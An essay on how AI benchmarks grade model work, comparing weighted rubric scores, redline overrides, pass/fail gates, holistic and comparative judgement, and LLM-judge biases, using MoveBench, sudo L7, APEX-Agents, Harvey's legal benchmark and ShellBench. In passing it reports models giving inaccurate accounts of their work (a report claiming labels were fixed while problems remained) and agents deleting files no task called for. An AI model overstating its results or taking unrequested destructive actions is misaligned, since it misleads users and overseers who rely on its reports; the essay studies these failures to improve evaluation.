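If one judge can zero an answer, one mistaken verdict can wipe out good work. Li, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *MoveBench*, reduce this risk with a vote. Their benchmark tests language models as fitness coaches on 809 questions, of which 499 are open-ended. Three LLM judges award points for each open-ended answer, and each also decides separately whether the answer crosses a "redline". Redlines cover medical claims beyond a coach's role, unsafe advice such as running through worsening joint pain, and invented physiology. With $e_k$ for the points that judge $k$ awards, and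 $b_k = 1$ if that judge reports a redline, the score is

$$e = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b_1 + b_2 + b_3 \geq 2 \\ 0.35e_1 + 0.35e_2 + 0.30e_3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single redline vote has no effect on the score.

One of the published rubrics shows why the override is necessary. It grades a workout plan for a woman with mild joint discomfort who asks for a gentle recovery session of six to ten minutes. The plan can earn 23 points, seven of them for formatting and readability but only three for training safety. If the points were simply added up, a well-formatted plan that included advice to push through joint pain could lose all three safety points and still score 87%. Under the override, that plan scores zero if two judges notice the unsafe advice.

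But the redlines cover harmful things that a plan contains, and a plan can also be dangerous because of what it leaves out. A plan that never tells the woman to stop when her joints hurt loses a point for safety instructions and perhaps another for risk warnings, but keeps more than 90% of the total. A reply that doesn't tell a stroke patient to call an ambulance fails in the same way.

Voting helps only if each judge is usually right. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes and each wrongly flags 5% of safe answers. At least two of them will agree on a false alarm only 0.7% of the time. If each judge misses 20% of real violations, the panel misses about 10%. But if the danger is subtle and each judge misses it 60% of the time, the panel misses it 65% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Voting helps even less when the judges share a blind spot.

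Li and colleagues compared the judges with an expert reference on 300 rubric criteria. The judges' scores came within 0.2 of the reference on 62% to 76% of criteria, while individual experts' scores did so on 81% to 86%. These figures cover rubric criteria in general, so the judges may do better or worse on redlines.

The 15 models' overall scores ranged from 0.875 to 0.943, but those figures include multiple-choice questions, to which the override doesn't apply. On open-ended questions, the best model, Claude 4.6 Opus, scored 0.917. The 8% it lost could come from a few dangerous plans that scored zero, or from small faults spread over many safe ones. Li and colleagues advise reporting the override rate separately in detailed analyses, which would distinguish the two cases.

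### A pass rule for the most serious criteria

A benchmark can also drop the score and check only whether the work meets its essential criteria. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) test coding agents this way in *sudo L7*. They work at Surge AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI models. The "L7" in the title is a job grade for staff engineers, whose value lies largely in noticing what a request leaves out.

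Engineers at that level or above wrote the 60 tasks, 38 of them in private code that companies use in production. They built each task around a point where a leading model had failed. The requests are deliberately vague ("Make this faster"), and sometimes the right response is a warning or a question with no code. The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. Each criterion has one of four severity levels, except those for extra credit.

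| Severity | Meaning | Criteria | Can fail an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | The point of the task, at most two per task | 69 | yes |
| Critical | Missing it sinks the work | 305 | yes |
| Major | Missing it may sink the work | 632 | no |
| Minor | Worth getting right, rarely decisive | 191 | no |
| Extra credit | Goes beyond the request | 90 | no |

An attempt passes only if it meets every crux and critical criterion, and partially meeting one counts as missing it. There are 374 of these gating criteria, about six per task. More than half of them are not about whether the code works. Of the 90 criteria on truthful reporting, 66 are gating.

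The grader is an AI agent that reads the record of the attempt, inspects and runs the code, and gives a verdict on each criterion. It doesn't receive the severities, so they can't make it stricter or more lenient on the criteria that decide the result. Heiner and colleagues apply the severities afterwards, so they can also re-score the stored verdicts under another rule without grading again. In LifeSearch, by contrast, the judge receives the must-have labels, but the scoring formula doesn't use them.

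Three Claude models lead the November 2026 leaderboard, which covers 19 models with three attempts per task. Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the older Claude Fable 5.1 passed between 31% and 34%, and the other 13 models passed between 9.4% and 18.9%. With only 60 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a margin of error of 7 to 13 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain, though they clearly lead the bottom 13.

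Requiring a model to meet several criteria at once magnifies differences between models. A model that independently meets each of six gating criteria 90% of the time passes 53% of attempts, while one that meets each 75% of the time passes 18%. So the wide gap on the leaderboard could come from a much smaller gap in how often the models meet each criterion. A user who needs all six at once will still experience the wide gap.

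Two of Opus 5.5's failures show what the rule adds. One task was to correct unreliable fraud labels in a model's training data. Opus did more of the repair work than Sonnet 5.5, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet reported one real bug it had fixed, the checks it had added to expose other problems, and what it could not fix without the actual data. Heiner and colleagues cite this as an example of Sonnet's caution winning it tasks that Opus lost.

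The user doesn't know that a sentence in Opus's report is wrong, and may train a fraud detector on bad labels as a result. A rubric that added up repairs would probably still have favoured Opus, and one could object that its report needed only that sentence corrected. But the argument for a gate is strongest when a failure is both harmful and hard to see, as this one is.

The second case comes from a charitable-giving app. A user asked for a way to split a donation between several organisations. Opus built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed. But the app already had this feature, and Opus had come across the code for it. The company would now have two systems for one job. The rubric rewards an agent that points to the existing feature and asks what the user needs. Adding up points for working functions and thorough tests would have hidden the fact that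 nobody needed the work.

Gates like these could lead developers to build agents that warn about everything. In one task, the agent must correct a typo in a file for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers, and notice that deploying the correction could replace a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. If every task hid such a danger, constant warnings would improve an agent's score. Heiner and colleagues therefore also include tasks where the request is sound and the agent should do only what is necessary.

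### Listing only what is required

The designs so far sort a long rubric into essential and lesser criteria. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) includes only the essential ones. Its 480 tasks cover investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Each rubric has between 1 and 10 criteria, 4.06 on average, and each criterion describes something required to complete the task. An attempt passes only if it meets them all. Harvey also requires an attempt to meet every criterion, but some of its rubrics have dozens.

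A single criterion can check several steps at once. In one task, the agent must report a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts. The rubric doesn't need separate points for opening the right files or choosing the right row, because an agent that makes either mistake will usually get the ratio wrong.

When every criterion must be met, a short rubric also leaves less room for judging errors. Vidgen and colleagues compared their LLM judge with experts on 747 verdicts and found that it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that an answer had met. If such errors are independent, a flawless answer would pass a rubric with four criteria about 93% of the time, but one with 22 criteria only 66% of the time.

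But a short list is more likely to omit something important. Vidgen and colleagues separately counted 36 of 30,720 runs in which an agent deleted files although no task called for it. The criteria describe the output the user asked for, so an agent could produce the right figure, delete a client's documents and still pass. A conduct gate like the ones in ExpertCrowd-SWE would cover such deletions without lengthening each rubric.

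In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of attempts. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on version 1.1 of the benchmark.

The January tests also measured how consistently a model passes the same task, which an average pass rate hides. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of its attempts. It passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight tries, but only 11.0% on all eight. Someone who has to rely on every attempt, and can't check several and keep a good one, would care about the 11% rather than the 40%.

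### Near misses and lost information

Defenders of weighted scores object that all pass/fail grading, including strict gates, discards information and penalizes near misses. This matters more the closer the failed attempts came to passing. Two of the benchmarks publish both a strict result and a partial score, which together let a reader calculate the average score of the failed runs. If a share $p$ of runs earns full marks and the average score across all runs is $m$, the failed runs average $(m - p)/(1 - p)$.

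| Benchmark and model | Runs with full marks | Average partial score | Average of the other runs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 39.5% | 20% |
| APEX-Agents, Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.0% | 11.5% | 8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 26.6% | 67.3% | 55% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.8% | 40.0% | 38% |

The objection is weak for APEX-Agents. Failed runs by Gemini 3 Flash met only a fifth of the requirements on average, so at most 27% of them could have met three-quarters or more. The eight models also rank in the same order on the partial and strict scores, apart from a tie on the strict one. The objection is stronger for ExpertCrowd-SWE, where Opus 5.5 typically completed more than half of a task it didn't finish.

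Supporters of gates can answer that a benchmark could publish both the gated result, for people who want to use the work, and the partial score, for people who want to improve the system. Vidgen and colleagues rank models by the strict pass rate, but note that the share of criteria met can be more informative for training because it rewards partial progress. Heiner and colleagues also compute a severity-weighted score that credits partial progress, though their leaderboard ranks models by pass rate alone.

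This answer works only if the second number is a partial score. Lu and colleagues report both a pass rate and a score for FrontierCode, but a patch that fails a blocker counts as zero in both. If a model passes 50% of the time and scores 45%, its passing patches earned 90% on average. Neither figure shows how close the failed patches came to passing. To show that, Cognition would have to publish the weighted sum before failed patches are set to zero.

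People who republish the results may also leave out a second number. Epoch AI's chart of FrontierCode 1.1, for example, shows the score but not the pass rate. Readers lose little there, because the score already includes the gate. But if someone reprinted only the partial scores from APEX-Agents, readers would see 39.5% for a model that completed 24.0% of its attempts.

Publishing two numbers doesn't help with failures that no single criterion describes. The largest group of criteria in sudo L7 is the 632 major ones, about ten per task, each of which "may sink the work" if missed. Missing them can't fail an attempt, so an agent could miss all ten on a task and still pass, although few engineers would accept the result. Requiring every major criterion to be met would reject attempts in which a single miss did no harm. A rule could limit how many an attempt may miss, but two misses that make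 each other worse may matter more than four unrelated ones.

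## The case for overall judgement

Two faults that are minor on their own can be dangerous together. In a hypothetical example, a reply about painkillers tells the user to take another tablet whenever the pain returns, and it omits the maximum daily dose. A user who knows the limit can avoid harm from the first fault, and a user who takes tablets on a fixed schedule can avoid harm from the second. Together, the faults could lead to an overdose. A rubric could include a criterion for this pair, but a rubric with 22 criteria has 231 possible pairs, and the one for Harvey's acquisition task, with 57 criteria, has 1,596. Supporters of overall judgement conclude that someone has to read the whole work and give one verdict on it.

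### Sadler's objection to preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues for overall judgement of university coursework that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations. Graders who work from fixed criteria often find that the total doesn't match their view of the work. An essay may strike them as brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, or do well on every criterion and still be mediocre. Many then adjust the separate marks until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves, so some rubric scores reflect an overall judgement rather than a separate judgement of each criterion.

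Sadler criticizes the list of criteria as well as the arithmetic used to combine the scores. Published rubrics for essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists, so any one rubric leaves most of them out. Eventually an essay's decisive fault will be one the rubric doesn't list, and a grader who has promised to use only the listed criteria can't count it. Criteria also overlap. Once a grader has marked "coherence", for example, there may be little left to assess under "structure", even though the two look distinct on paper.

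Supporters of gates would agree with Sadler that an essay that barely addresses the question should get no credit for its presentation. But the objection to lists also applies to gates, because a gate only catches failures its author foresaw.

Sadler proposes that graders test a list of criteria by looking for work that is clearly excellent but doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good. The list is adequate if they can't find or invent either kind. The second search matters more for safety, and FrontierCode's maintainers did something like it when they tried to pass their own rubrics with bad solutions.

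Sadler offers little evidence for the argument, relying largely on conversations with academics and not counting how often total scores differ from overall judgements. Sadler also excludes work whose quality depends only on measurable performance, such as a problem-solving method that needs only to be correct, efficient and robust.

### A scale built from comparisons

An obvious weakness of overall grades is that one grader's 7 is another's 5, and LLM judges have the same problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian exam essays. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the harshest and most lenient judges differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

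In comparative judgement, graders see two pieces of work and choose the better one instead of giving marks. Jones and Davies (2023) explain in *Comparative judgement in education research* that the method assumes people are more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them one at a time. For example, people agree on which of two objects is heavier even though their guesses at an object's weight vary.

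The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a scale. Each work $i$ has a score $v_i$, and the chance that a grader prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{v_A - v_B}}{1 + e^{v_A - v_B}}$$

When two works have equal scores, each wins half the comparisons between them. In Jones and Davies's example, a student with a score of 1.65 beats one with −0.72 in 91% of comparisons, but beats one with 1.54 in only 53%. In practice, a program calculates the scores from the graders' choices. It starts with rough scores and calculates how many comparisons each work should have won. It then raises the scores of works that won more than that, lowers the others, and repeats until expected and actual wins match. With only two works, if A wins nine of ten comparisons with B, the gap between their scores settles at $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

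Graders don't need to compare every pair of essays. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but a common guideline is ten comparisons per essay, or 1,000 in total, with each essay appearing in about 20.

AQA's *Comparative Judgement*, an exam board's guide to the method, cites a review in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* raises the possibility that the gain comes at least partly from having many examiners judge each script and from the statistical model, both of which an exam board could combine with ordinary marks. Jones and Davies also warn that reliability figures can be too high when software uses earlier results to pick the pairs of scripts to compare.

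Pooling many graders' choices can also reintroduce compensation. Suppose graders compare a polished answer that has a fatal omission with a plain, safe one, and only those who notice the omission choose the safe answer. If 60% notice, the polished answer wins 40% of the time and scores only 0.41 lower, and if 40% notice, it scores higher. Because the scores are relative, even the top answer may omit the call to an ambulance.

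### Experts judging whole pieces of AI work

The best-known AI benchmark of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation read a request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, at least one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. On the 220 public tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human work. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

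A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses were. GPT-5 lost mainly through formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore asked other experts to grade a sample of GPT-5's losses by severity. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic failures, about 3% of all ratings, were errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation of fraud. In 23% of cases the new expert preferred the model's work. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the human version. The first round had counted all of these simply as losses. The second round left out GPT-5's wins, so it couldn't reveal any dangerous faults that the first expert had missed in them.

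A study published in March 2026 by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, suggests that software does not belong with the work Sadler set aside, even though automated tests can check whether it functions. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automated tests. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they did not know who or what had written any of the patches.

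The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. To correct for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. After the correction, merge rates were still 24 percentage points below test pass rates on average (35 points without it), and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or broke the project's conventions, others damaged code elsewhere, and some didn't fix the reported problem even though they had passed the tests. The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue.

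The correction is rough because it allows for good patches that a maintainer wrongly rejects but not for bad ones that a maintainer wrongly accepts. It may therefore make the agents look better than they are. On the other hand, unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

METR's result is good evidence that a fixed set of checks misses faults that matter to the people who would use the work. It is weaker evidence that no list could include those faults, because many of them are of a kind that FrontierCode already lists as blockers.

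### One rubric, one score

LLM judges can also be more accurate when they give one score than when they answer many small questions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research institute RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric with an LLM judge:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score.
- **List of items:** the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each item in a separate call, and a program adds them up.
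- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, with weights tuned on artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail before the judge uses it.
- **DSPy optimisation:** software adjusts the judge's instructions to reduce its errors on artificial examples.

They used five judge models and four sets of work that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 596 replies to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. They measured error as the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 means the judge was off by a tenth of the scale on average.

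| Work graded | Alternative to the single rubric | GPT-4.1: single rubric | GPT-4.1: alternative | GPT-4o mini: single rubric | GPT-4o mini: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Decomposition | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Replies to harmful requests | Decomposition | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

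Across all five judges, the single rubric had a lower error than the list or the decomposition in 17 of 20 comparisons. The three exceptions all involved smaller models judging the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on those answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it worked through a list, perhaps because small models struggle with many criteria at once. Metaprompting and DSPy were erratic. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, both raised the error on harmful requests above 0.43.

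Dev and colleagues rate the single rubric best and say that it cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. But that figure compares it with weaker judge models that also used a single rubric, so the improvement comes mostly from the better model. The comparisons in the table are more relevant because they keep the judge model the same.

Even those results partly depend on how the experts graded. They had given the essays overall grades, which favors a judge that does the same. On the harmful requests, the experts decided only whether the model had complied, and splitting that one question into nine parts probably gave weight to things that didn't matter. The list did best on the biology answers, which the experts had graded from lists.

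Like preference accuracy, average error is barely affected by rare failures. Overrating 2% of answers by 0.8 of the scale raises the average error by only 0.016, which is less than most of the differences in the table. The winning method could therefore be worse at catching failures on the essential criterion.

### What else raises an overall verdict

When a weighted sum hides a failure, anyone can still find the failed verdict in the records, whereas an overall score of 8 out of 10 has no separate verdicts to check. Sadler admits that researchers have documented problems with overall grading since the 1920s. Graders get tired, their standards drift, and a run of good essays makes the next one look worse. They also let one strong impression influence the rest of their judgement, which is known as the halo effect.

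Professional polish can make flawed work look competent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), several models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which included drafting a ruling. GPT-4.1's ruling had the format and tone of a real one, and non-experts could have mistaken it for professional work. The examining committee gave it 37 out of 100 because the legal analysis was deeply flawed. Grades from an LLM judge differed substantially from the committee's.

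Sunkavalli measured the halo effect on the Brazilian essays, which had separate scores for five skills. After removing the part of the scores that the essay's quality and the judge's severity could explain, Sunkavalli found that a judge's scores for different skills still correlated at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the judges scored each skill in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls in its main tests for this reason.

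Human graders may be no better than LLM judges. On two sets of English essays, the more susceptible of two trained human graders showed at least as much halo effect as any LLM judge, though Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved.

These results don't contradict RAND's. Halo blurs the differences between separate scores but doesn't necessarily make the total less accurate. But a grader needs those differences to find an answer that is good in every respect but one, so separate calls are safer for essential criteria.

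Length has a similar effect. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, the judges picked the longer answer in 68.7% of the cases where people saw a tie and the judge did not. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less. The problem persists in newer models, since all five 2026 LLM judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) were biased towards verbosity. In the invented stroke case, such a bias would favour the thorough answer that never mentions an ambulance. But a preference for the longer of two equally good answers doesn't show how often length outweighs a fatal fault.

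The evidence on position bias is mixed. The same five judges had almost no tendency to favour an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found biases ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The bias can be much worse when the choice is hard. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries and could not call a tie, and swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of pairs in one set of long texts.

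A benchmark can remedy position bias simply by showing each pair in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie. Length bias has no equivalent remedy, because shortening an answer changes what it says.

Adding more LLM judges helps less than adding more teachers might. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.21$. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

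$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

High agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that they are right, because the models may share blind spots. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies GDPval's method with an LLM in place of the experts. Its three candidate judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with each other. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

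### Asking for the decisive fault first

Supporters of overall judgement can answer the objection that it leaves no trace of its reasons by having the judge name the most serious fault before giving a verdict, so that other people can check the reason. Nobody seems to have tested exactly this on answers that fail the essential criterion, but three 2026 experiments come close.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight models as court judges, with an error planted in a lawyer's argument. Telling the models that they had to confront such errors raised the share of rulings that named and corrected the error from 9% to 25%. Claude Opus 5 rose from 53% to 84%, while two models didn't improve at all. Few rulings adopted the error (2.9%), and the instruction didn't change how often that happened. The instruction therefore led more rulings to show readers that the argument contained an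 error, but it didn't make the rulings more accurate.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on medical agents' work containing planted errors and found that the evidence they saw mattered more than their instructions. Judges who saw only the final answer couldn't detect errors that left it unchanged, scoring about zero on discrimination for those errors, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges also saw the agent's actions and the patient records it had retrieved, the discrimination score across all planted errors reached 0.75. Changing the instructions moved the score by at most 0.10. Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made them worse at spotting misreported clinical values, perhaps because a plausible explanation is reassuring.

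A judge also can't name a fault that it doesn't understand. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), judges had to commit to their own answer before grading someone else's. This helped on one programming task and backfired on another that neither judge could solve. On the first task, the more expensive judge had praised a bug that its own solutions also contained. It solved the task in one of three attempts, while a cheaper judge solved it every time. Two tasks with three attempts each are too few to establish a pattern, but the results suggest checking that a judge can do the task before trusting its verdict.

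If the judge must also fail any work in which it names a decisive fault, it is applying a gate whose criterion it writes after reading the work. Such a gate can catch the unlisted faults that concern Sadler, and the judge gives a reason that others can dispute. But developers can't know the criterion in advance, and different judges may choose different ones. METR's maintainers worked in roughly this way and rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously accepted.

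## How often high AI benchmark scores conceal an essential failure

That a weighted sum can hide an essential failure follows from arithmetic. How often it does so is a question about real answers. To settle it, a benchmark's designers could take all the answers that score at least some threshold $t$ and count the ones that fail an essential criterion:

$$\text{masking rate} = \frac{\text{answers that score at least } t \text{ and fail an essential criterion}}{\text{answers that score at least } t}$$

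Benchmarks seldom publish how often a high score conceals an essential failure. Several publish both a partial score and a strict pass rate for the same runs. The gap between the two can be very large, but it does not measure how often high scores conceal essential failures.

### Harvey's legal benchmark

*Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modelled on how a law firm partner assigns work to an associate. The agent receives an instruction of about fifty words and a folder of documents, only some of them relevant, and must produce something a lawyer could review. In the task about a $458 million acquisition, the folder holds eight important contracts among other papers. The agent must find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

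The task's writers planted nine legal issues in those documents. Four to nine of the 57 criteria apply to each issue, covering the facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. Across the benchmark, criteria also cover citations, deadlines and formatting choices.

All-pass grading fails a memo for missing any criterion, whether the miss is an overlooked risk or a formatting choice. Harvey argues that finding eight of ten risks is not 80% useful. That is a good reason to fail a memo for a missed risk, but a much weaker reason to fail it for a formatting choice.

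Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs the benchmark on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. On its November leaderboard, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 44 models, meeting 96.3% of the criteria but completing 27.1% of the tasks. A law firm that saw only the 96.3% figure would expect finished work nearly every time.

### What the 69-point gap contains

Long rubrics produce a gap like this even when every miss is trivial. Harvey's public set has about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks, or 60 per task. If an agent met each criterion with a probability of 0.963, independently of the others, it would complete a task with probability

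$$0.963^{60} \approx 0.10$$

Gemini 4 Argon completes 27% of tasks rather than 10% because its misses are concentrated in some tasks, leaving others with none. Differences in difficulty and rubric length could explain part of this. One mistake can also fail several criteria. For example, an attempt on *GDP.xlsx* left out some of the eight codes that a medical form uses for housebound patients, so it failed both the criterion requiring all eight codes and the one requiring a value for each.

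The same calculation works for other models on the board, assuming that the private tasks also average 60 criteria:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed | Completed if misses were independent (calculated) | Criteria missed per failed task (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Wonder Full | 96.1% | 23.3% | 9% | 3.0 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% | 7% | 3.3 |
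| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% | 4% | 3.9 |

Gemini 4 Argon's failed memos still met about 95% of their criteria. Readers can't tell from the two published percentages whether the missed criteria were essential. Three misses might include a wrong figure for the client's exposure, which could be essential, or they might involve only a citation, a deadline and a heading.

An average of three missed criteria per failed memo limits how often the agent can have overlooked an issue altogether. In the acquisition task, overlooking an issue would normally mean missing at least four criteria. If every rubric worked that way, and every failed memo missed at least one criterion, the agent could have overlooked a whole issue in at most about two-thirds of the failed memos. In the rest, it would have found every issue but got some detail wrong.

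Judging errors could also explain a good part of the gap. Vidgen and colleagues measured a 1.9% rate of false fails for APEX-Agents. At that rate, a flawless memo would pass all 60 criteria only 32% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon's 27% would be close to the highest score any agent could get. Harvey uses different judges, which may be better or worse, and has already removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet.

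The size of the gap also depends on how the partial score is defined. Vals AI used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it. It now averages the two judges' results, as Harvey does, which raises the partial score and widens the gap even though the agents' work is the same.

A second public leaderboard shows the same pattern with different rules. In the July results in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 ranked first, meeting 93.6% of criteria and completing 14.2% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 met 91.1% of criteria and completed 7.5% of tasks, and 13 of the 28 models completed no tasks. Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, uses one judge instead of two and its own software for running the agents, so its scores aren't comparable with Vals AI's. It also requires the exact filename, while Harvey's version accepts a near match.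 An agent could therefore find every risk and still fail because it saved the memo under the wrong name.

Agents do not always finish more tasks in the kinds of work where their partial scores are higher. Averaged across the models on the Vals AI board, agents met the most criteria in intellectual property and in mergers and acquisitions, at 94.8% each, but they completed the most tasks in energy and natural resources.

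The gap between partial credit and full completion looks like an even worse measure when compared across a benchmark with short rubrics. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 184 errands on one fictional man's computer, with an average of 6.5 criteria per errand. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% in partial credit and met every criterion on 55.4% of the errands.

| | Gemini 4 Argon on the legal benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 on MyPCBench |
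|---|---|---|
| Average partial score | 96.3% | 81.8% |
| Tasks with every criterion met | 27.1% | 55.4% |
| Gap in points | 69 | 26 |
| Average partial score of failed tasks (calculated) | 95% | 59% |

The gap is far smaller on MyPCBench, although the failed work there is far less complete. The gap depends so heavily on rubric length that it can't serve as even a rough estimate of masking.

### Source names and safety checks

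*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) shows how one kind of criterion can largely determine a strict pass rate. The study tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as replying to a clinic or checking freight charges. Each model ran in up to five harnesses, the programs through which a model reads files and takes actions, for a total of 84,600 attempts. The rubrics have a median of 7.5 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. Across 77 of the tasks, 87 criteria check only whether the answer names the files it relied on.

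One task is to choose a restaurant that everyone can reach, afford and eat at that evening. A saved web page lists one bistro as open, but an email confirms that it is closed for a private party. Another restaurant has two branches with similar names, one of them too far away. Of 846 attempts, 828 ended with the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. In 518 of the failed attempts, the only unmet requirement was to name the sources used.

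Without the source checks, 738 attempts would have passed, raising the pass rate from 26% to 87%. The checks are fair because the user asked for the names of the files used to determine the budget and timing. But an assistant that omits those names has still found a suitable restaurant. If the essential failure is choosing the wrong restaurant, 2% of attempts failed that way, while 74% failed under the strict rule.

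Koc and colleagues picked that single task as an illustration. Their overall pass rates include all 87 source criteria, so it is impossible to tell from them how far the scores would rise on the other tasks.

ShellBench comes much closer to a masking rate with its safety criteria, which make up 381 of the 721. These check whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step, and Koc and colleagues report them separately from correctness:

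| | Met every safety criterion | Failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Met every correctness criterion | 36,301 | 4,560 |
| Failed a correctness criterion | 33,858 | 9,870 |

The table omits 11 attempts that the judge could not resolve. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed on safety. A rubric that checked only correctness would have given those failing attempts full marks. Even if the rubric also included safety criteria, an attempt that failed only one of eight equally weighted criteria would score 87.5%.

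Incorrect attempts failed on safety 23% of the time, about twice as often as correct ones, so correctness and safety are somewhat correlated. Still, almost a third of the attempts that failed on safety had done everything else right.

The rate also differs between models with similar leaderboard scores. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 58.8% of its attempts and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 58.7%. Among attempts that met every correctness criterion, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on safety 4.2% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 13.8%. A user who checks the work for correctness but not safety would run more than three times the risk of a safety failure with Gemini.

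The 11.2% may not be a rate of essential failures, because the safety criteria vary in importance. Some are clearly essential. In one task, 24% of attempts mishandled a screenshot that showed a token for uploading files to a bank. In another, 40% failed a criterion against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of charges from the wrong month. But the safety criteria also include recognizing that an old train journey is out of date. An agent can fail some criteria by not mentioning something, and Koc and colleagues warn that the counts don't measure harm.

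The judge's errors could make the 11.2% too high or too low. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they confirmed only 10 of 17 fails. If that rate held throughout, the 11.2% would drop to less than 7%. They also rejected 3 of 84 passes. A typical task has about four safety criteria, so if errors were independent and occurred at that rate, the judge would miss a failure in more than a tenth of attempts. The sample is too small to show which kind of error has the larger effect.

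### A minimum that changed almost nothing

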